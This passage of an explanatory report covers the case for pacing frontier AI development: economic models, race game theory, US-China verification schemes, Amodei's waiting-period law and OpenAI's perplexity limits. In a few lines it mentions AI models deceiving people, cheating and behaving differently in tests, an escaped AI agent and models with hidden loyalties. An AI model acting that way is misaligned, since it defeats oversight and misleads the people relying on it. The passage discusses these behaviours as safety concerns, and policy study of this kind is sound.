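Even people alive today have different interests in a delay. By Bostrom's figures, someone in their early twenties in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. If both think only of themselves, the older person needs a reduction in the risk from AI more than fifty times as large to accept a year's delay. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are ill or poor also favours an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

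He acknowledges that waiting longer would be more attractive if ageing could be treated without superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely that is. The possibility gives people who want to slow down superintelligence a good reason to speed up medical AI.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. He starts from the value of a year of life, which American estimates put at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

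In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

growth rate / yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 10 and the right side starts at 6, so they should begin. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

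When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of income makes people happier by the same amount, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If money can improve life only up to a limit, they should stop much sooner. In one version, they become 57% richer over 4.5 years, accept a 4% risk of extinction and then stop. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

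His second model also includes longer lives. It assumes the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and calculates how large that risk can be before they should refuse. The table uses the version in which what money can do is limited.

| What AI brings | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29% |

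Even infinite wealth justifies only a little more risk than fast growth does, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies much more. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk can be measured in the same units, because both change how long people can expect to live. The economic case for speed is therefore fairly weak by itself and depends heavily on whether AI will extend lives.

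In this model, placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer, because more would be lost. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so that result does not show that a delay would do much harm. Every future generation would miss out on longer lives if AI were never adopted, but those generations would lose almost nothing from a one-year delay. He writes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, a possibility his model leaves out.

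Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) added safety work to the model. In August 2025, he reported a mistake in the code that calculated the best pause length. In the corrected results, some pause is best in cases where the original code had missed it.

### What people would do with the time

All of these calculations depend on safety improving during a delay, which will happen only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that a delay of a year or two would now be valuable.

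He is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned less from a pause in 2023. But a pause can also give people time to build institutions. The 2023 letter asked laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety rules, which they could have started on with weak models. In 2026, outside investigators still had to read the Hugging Face transcripts in six unpaid days. A practised team of auditors would have helped, but such a team takes years to build.

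Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gives a more detailed list of uses for a delay in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He would like much better tools for seeing inside models, well-funded outside auditors who get plenty of practice, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. He would also put a lot of effort into automating alignment research and preparing for biological threats. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, though he calls his numbers "very approximate vibes".

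#### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei's argument about 2023 could also apply to 2026. If earlier models were too weak for us to learn much from, researchers in 2029 may say the same about today's models. By that logic, a company that wants to learn about alignment should hurry to build the next one. Bostrom prefers a late pause for similar reasons.

One reply is that today's models already show failures worth fixing, such as cheating and behaving differently in tests. Some of this research doesn't need the strongest models, since Chen and colleagues' agents did most of their work on a small model. Researchers would still have to wait for more capable systems to study failures that appear only in those systems.

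A better reply is that developers can build stronger models and spend longer studying each one. Suppose it takes six months to understand a new model's faults. If the company releases the next model after three months, researchers are always at least one model behind. If it waits nine months, they can use what they learned. Samuel Hammond, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that such gaps used to occur by accident because human work was slow. He wants companies to create them deliberately as AI takes over more of the research.

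#### Whether a delay stores up compute

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because there may always be a reason to wait a little longer.

The objection most relevant to scaling is that companies might keep buying chips or improving algorithms during a pause in training. When the pause ended, they could make a sudden jump in capability, without anyone having learned from the models in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and then nobody can control it.

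The growth rates estimated by Genewein and colleagues imply that developers would return from a two-year pause with about 127 times as much effective compute if hardware, spending and algorithms all kept up their present pace. If spending stayed flat and algorithms stopped improving, cheaper calculation alone would give them only 2.25 times as much.

The real increase would probably be well below 127-fold, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, and algorithms are hard to improve without large experiments. Even a 127-fold increase would only bring developers to where they would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two more years. The danger is that all the new capabilities might arrive within a few months.

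Amodei's answer is to pace development instead of stopping it. Developers would keep using new compute, and people would see the intermediate models. A government that imposed a pause could likewise raise the limit on training in steps, but someone would have to enforce those limits just when companies had the most to gain from ignoring them. Bostrom's pause after AGI has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because AGI could help improve the algorithms during the pause.

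### What researchers and the public want

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate, and 38% a faster one. Judging by the 2025 AAAI survey, opposition to an outright halt was stronger.

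The American public is more cautious. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention cures, so the results are weak evidence of how long people would wait for them.

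That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, which is a reason to be careful with the poll's wording.

All of these surveys came before the Hugging Face attack, and "slower" may now mean something different from what it did in 2023. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed a 2026 letter about pacing, told his readers he wants only a temporary slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, the rate Ball has in mind is still much faster than today's.

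## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

A company that slows its own work can't make its competitors do the same. If they keep going, it may lose customers and investors while the danger stays almost as large. Companies usually give this as their reason for not slowing down alone, and governments make much the same argument about each other.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B, in illustrative units.

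| Choices | No shared danger | Racing endangers both |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| A slows down, B races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a shared danger, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather slow down together than race together, because a race is expensive and leaves neither ahead. But if B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B.

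In the right-hand column, if either company races, it creates a danger, such as loss of control, that lowers each company's payoff by 2. A now does better to slow down if B does, but still does better to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each company would slow down if it were sure the other would too.

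The more dangerous racing is, the less confident A needs to be that B will slow down. If racing lowers each company's payoff by h instead of 2, A should slow down when the chance that B will do so is above 1/h. A needs to be more than 50% confident when h is 2, and more than 25% when h is 4. If h is below 1, even certainty that B will slow down is not enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

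Companies may race even when the danger is huge, because A can't remove the danger by stopping if B goes on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that when finishing second is harmful, competitors may race to AGI however large the catastrophe would be. But A should slow down, even alone, if its own racing adds enough to the danger. For example, if a second racer raised the harm to each company from 2 to 4, A would get −2 by racing against B and −1 by slowing down.

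Promises don't help much in either game. In the stag hunt, A gains if B slows down even when A is secretly racing, so A has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it. Verification is more useful and can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are yearly, and both companies would abandon a four-year agreement and race once either caught the other cheating, a company gains by cheating only if it stays secret for more than two years. But this assumes that a cheater's lead disappears once the other company responds. If a few months of secret work were enough to automate AI research, inspectors would have to catch cheating much faster.

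### Whether rivals should know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins by building the first powerful AI, and if disaster follows, everyone gets nothing.

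Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and consider losing as bad as a disaster. The leader then sets its safety level equal to its lead, so with a lead of 0.3 it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams with equal capabilities cut safety to zero. If losing without a disaster were worth half as much as winning, the follower would have less reason to gamble, and the same leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study how a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits could make losing less bad.

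Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can increase the danger. They considered two teams that see losing as being as bad as disaster, with capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability, but averages 67% if both teams know both capabilities. This is because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to cut, while a team without that information may cut safety and gain nothing.

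Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond a steadily rising safety threshold, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Among the main strategies they compare, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. If companies can hide new capabilities until release, pacing is harder to sustain because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds.

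The difference between the two models is mostly about timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a cheater they catch, which is closer to how real companies behave. Armstrong's model would become more realistic near a point where a small lead decided the outcome.

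Fudenberg and Koh also show that when two companies are tied at the safety threshold, pacing is better for both only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they would give up. If racing made profits grow by 50% a year and pacing by 30%, the risk would have to be above roughly 20% a year. The required risk is extremely high because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. Counting harm to everyone else would make pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh note, but a company's shareholders don't bear most of that harm.

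### Competing companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the prisoner's dilemma to the AI industry. The stag hunt better describes the situation of people like Amodei and Altman, who want a common slowdown. But a company that sees little danger is still playing a prisoner's dilemma, and its competitors have to take that into account.

The number of companies also matters. If a company has four competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 66%. With eight competitors, the chance that all of them do is 43%.

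Companies in the same country have a solution that countries lack, because their government can punish any company that races. In the first column of the table, a fine of more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. Without such a law, companies would have to police one another, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law. Amodei has asked for narrow antitrust exemptions.

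An American law would still leave Chinese companies free to race, which is why so many arguments about pacing end up being about China.

### The China argument

After the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Eddie Wu's road map to superintelligence at Alibaba. On this view, the United States should race even if it would prefer that nobody did.

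*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test that conclusion. In its model, two states can each pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If two equal rivals both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If one races alone and is sure to win, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Pausing together is better when C is above about 2.3.

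A government that puts the risk of human extinction at 15% should prefer a joint pause if it considers extinction more than 2.3 times as bad as winning the race is good, and most people would say it is. If the government puts the risk at 1%, extinction has to be more than 49 times as bad. Two governments can therefore agree about how bad extinction would be and still disagree about pausing. They also have to trust each other, since both may prefer a joint pause and still race for fear that the other will.

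The threshold also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold in the simplified version would fall from 2.3 to about 1.3. The full model also includes a more difficult case, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

Two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. It shows that a pause can be in a state's interest, but not that the United States and China are in that position now.

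*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The table leaves out this effect because both companies choose at the same time. In practice, Chinese leaders who believe the United States is seeking a decisive advantage have a stronger reason to seek one themselves, so American efforts to stay ahead could create some of the competition they are meant to counter.

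#### The lead and export controls

How much the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, the lead would last about 14 months.

It could last longer if Chinese companies depend on American research. Kokotajlo thinks they largely do, so slowing the United States would also slow China. DeepSeek's quick reproduction of OpenAI's reasoning methods fits his view, though a company that is good at copying may also make discoveries of its own once there is less to copy.

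The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money, which is decent evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek still produced R1 under the controls, which also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so it is hard to know how much of the seven months the controls explain.

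### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make the problem harder because nobody can recall them. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear these models are pushing advanced capabilities beyond any government's control.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A gap remained in late September 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index and Xiaomi reported 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi considered the best open-weight model. The difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months.

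If open-weight models are still about three months behind closed ones, a six-month pause by closed companies alone would probably put open-weight models ahead. This is a strong argument against a pact that covers only a few American companies, but a weaker one against a pact that includes China, because Xiaomi, DeepSeek and most other developers of leading open-weight models are Chinese companies with large clusters that their government could regulate.

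Such a pact would do nothing about models already in circulation, which a secret project could build on. It would probably also need to stop companies from publishing their strongest new models. Many people who distrust OpenAI and Anthropic would oppose that rule because they see open-weight models as the best protection against a few companies controlling AI.

### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed a way for the United States and China to slow down together in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* called the proposal a "verified slowdown". Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. *AI 2040* presents the slowdown as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

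The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. If alignment takes longer than expected, the pause continues.

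Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research and make it harder for anyone to build hidden loyalties into a model. Publishing training methods would also spread useful ideas to secret projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China, which would restrict dangerous research as well as the size of training runs.

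The scenario is slow only compared with a full race. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036 or 2037.

#### If the deal collapses

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also plan for the compute that both countries would have stored up by the time a deal broke down. They propose that each country build its new data centres within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory. They call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

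This may be the hardest part of the plan to get agreement on. Each government would have to put hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment where its main rival could destroy it, and Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host equipment that might be attacked.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't explain how the two countries would make decisions, only how they would watch each other's chips. If American officials thought a new model was safe and Chinese officials didn't, it isn't clear whose view would prevail. This gap could matter more than cheating, because the limit on capability has to rise many times.

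The authors put the chance that something like their plan happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%, though he considers every alternative worse. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

### What inspectors could check

Chips would be easier to inspect than software. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations brief (2025). The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Alexander says the equipment would take another year or two to develop.

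*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement, in three groups. Methods in the first group, such as studying satellite images or energy use, don't need the other country's permission. Those in the second need access to its data centres and chip factories. Those in the third need special hardware, such as chips that report their location. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location, so inspectors would want to combine several methods.

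The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had two million modern AI chips, 30,000 would stay hidden, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about three weeks. Inspectors couldn't rule out that someone was secretly training a powerful model. The project calculates that the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to produce superintelligence, because the open projects would have vastly more compute. That estimate assumes current training methods. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could train a human-level system, 30,000 chips would be far too many to leave untraced.

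Checking what a known data centre is doing is harder than finding it. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. Unlike serving customers, training changes the model's parameters, so inspectors could check whether the chips keep running an approved version. They couldn't see a researcher's idea for a more efficient algorithm, or know that a small experiment had succeeded.

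*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, discusses two further problems. Inspectors have to see enough to trust the results without learning military or commercial secrets. It is also much easier for a country to prove that one data centre follows the rules than that it has no others. The report concludes that verification may work for some agreements, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

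### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei called for one. On September 14, he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said slowing down would only help China, according to *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026). Huang thanked him for seeing through the trick. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, mostly from data centres, so Huang has at least as strong a financial interest in this argument as the people he was criticising.

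On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its auditors could help companies learn what their competitors are doing, but a company that speeds ahead would face no penalty under the accord. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, legally requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit the pace of development either.

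#### The argument for Trump's position

Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, a group that generally opposes regulation, defended Trump on Townhall. Like earlier accelerationists, he argues that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He sees good reason for suspicion in the fact that Anthropic asked for its antitrust exemption while preparing to list its shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. He would prefer a system in which companies compete and each is held responsible for its own failures under existing law.

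Ossowski also thinks the debate focuses too much on the most advanced models. By his figures, open-weight models already handle more than a third of the text that businesses process with AI, and many other companies sell computing power, applications and electricity. A slowdown designed around two companies could hurt all of them. Ordinary savers might suffer too, because the AI boom supports roughly 40% of the American stock market, according to Axios.

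The public has little trust in a central regulator. In a Pew survey that Ossowski cites, 67% of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI, although 60% did not trust the companies either. He blames the companies' frightening warnings for turning people against a technology that about half of Americans now use.

The strongest part of the argument concerns China. Arms treaties do break down, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal about two years after it took effect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than either. If the United States stays ahead, it can still choose to slow down later. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues supports this, since a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. If the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, the country also won't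 have given up growth and medical progress for nothing.

The complaint about incumbents is weaker against a law that applies only to the largest training runs, which start-ups can't afford. Existing law can make a company pay for an ordinary accident, but the damage from a catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay. A lead makes people safer only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. CBS News reported that Trump has said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

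### China's response

Trump has been more willing to talk to China than his phone call suggests. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Neither arrangement limits AI development, but the channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Regular meetings would also give officials a place to discuss how to verify a pact if they ever wanted one.

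The newsletter writer Zhou Zhou is suspicious of Amodei's essay, arguing that coordination between the leading American companies would protect their commercial advantage and their country's lead, and would let those companies help design the system meant to restrain them. Zhou is equally critical of Huang, and complains that the public has no real part in the debate.

Zhou doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and officials there may disagree. Alexander thinks China has a good reason to accept a deal, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But a pact that slowed both countries equally and left American chip restrictions in place would preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials would have much less reason to sign it.

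## What the AI companies proposed and did in 2026

While governments argued about China, the people building frontier models drafted their own proposals. In July, employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. By the end of November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had proposed a waiting period of a fixed number of days, and OpenAI had proposed a way to measure its models' progress. Both companies also held back some of their work while continuing to release stronger models.

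### The employees' letter

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. Other companies could not easily take up the offer because the industry had no agreed way to verify a slowdown.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed that gap the following month. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts 1,134 signatories from the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would not in itself have stopped any training runs.

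Fortune thought the wording was careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. Anthropic had just suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the government could already hold up a particular model, but it had few published rules for doing so and no way to slow every company at once.

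Some signatories went further than the letter. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said companies had to coordinate to survive it. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for each new level of capability. Delaying a public release would help give society that time, but it would do very little about Gao's concern, which was AI research speeding itself up inside the companies.

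### Amodei's plan of September

Amodei published his own plan on September 12, two months after the Hugging Face attack. He proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He wrote that this pacing does not mean halting training.

The outsiders would be embedded evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. This would let outsiders check a promise to slow down, though it wouldn't slow anyone down by itself. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

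Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that the two differ, because if an evaluator at Anthropic finds a broken promise, the worst immediate consequence is embarrassment.

Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He admits that some of this is legally difficult. The Lawfare contributor argues that even uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety. As quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei says the most effective way to pace AI is to regulate all American frontier companies, because regulation also applies to those that would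 not cooperate.

The most ambitious step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as one is possible and verifiable. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Amodei combines this offer with measures to hold China back, including export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still help build the next one.

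### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies in his second essay, published on November 30. The table shows what each of his five principles would restrict, based mainly on the summaries in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

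| Principle | What a company could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Train a frontier model, use it internally or release it without first assessing the risks |
| Testing and auditing | Rely only on its own tests, or go ahead with a model that the government blocks as unsafe |
| Embedded evaluators | Keep outside examiners away from its safety practices and risk controls |
| Speed limit | Use a much more capable new model to improve future models during the first 60 to 90 days |
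| Pacing | Train or deploy a model above set capability thresholds without matching safeguards |

Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. He says a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He also asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres.

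The pacing principle could restrict companies most, because it would let the government stop training altogether. It is also much less specific than the waiting period. Its effect would depend on the threshold, which would stop companies almost immediately if set slightly above today's models but might never affect them if set far above.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. He says today's AI can't do this but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it shapes the next one. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a qualified agency could extend the period considerably.

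Suppose a company's next model needs 120 days of work at the present pace, and its newest model would make that work 1.5 times as fast. If the company can use the new model at once, it finishes in 80 days. If it has to wait for 60 days, its older models keep working in the meantime and do half the job. The new model then helps with the other half, which takes 40 days, for a total of 100. In general, a wait of w days adds

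w × (1 − 1/g)

days, where g is the speed-up from the new model. The table applies this to the same 120 days of work.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

These speed-ups are only illustrative, but they show why the rule is attractive. It slows a company fairly little when AI gives modest help with research. If a new model suddenly made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would make the next model take more than five times as long as it otherwise would.

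The rule would slow the process without stopping it, since older models could go on improving AI. Its effect would also depend on how the law defined a much more capable model, because a company might avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Someone would also have to distinguish research on capabilities from research on safety, and a better method for training models to follow instructions could count as either.

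### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that companies should prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which would restrict what a company does with a new model, OpenAI's limits would apply to how capable the model could be.

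Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested how to measure this. He wants companies to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, which are logarithms of perplexity and fall as models improve. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

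Even so, OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit. As Constantin points out, it also hasn't said who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen if one didn't.

#### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so the same model gets very different scores on the two. The Chinchilla formula, which describes general text, puts the lowest possible loss at 1.69, so GPT-3.5 could not score 0.99 on that text as it did on code.

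A score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models score 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is nearly as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that started solving open mathematics problems. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring the loss per character.

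Differences in training data are harder to deal with. A model trained on a lot of code like OpenAI's would do well on this test without being better at anything else. OpenAI could let outsiders use its test, but it would then have to trust them with private code, and a competitor that saw the code could train on it.

In the one comparison between companies so far, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. That suggests a shared test is possible, at least between partners. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who supports the effort, says companies' scores are not directly comparable.

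Perplexity also doesn't measure anything a company does after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far more useful. A limit based only on perplexity would have reflected almost none of this progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, which is one reason he wants to use other measurements too.

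The measure also fits poorly with OpenAI's aim of limiting AI relative to people. Language models are already better than people at predicting text, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people at science or persuasion. Perplexity's main advantage is that developers can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has used the model. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes also considers it a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

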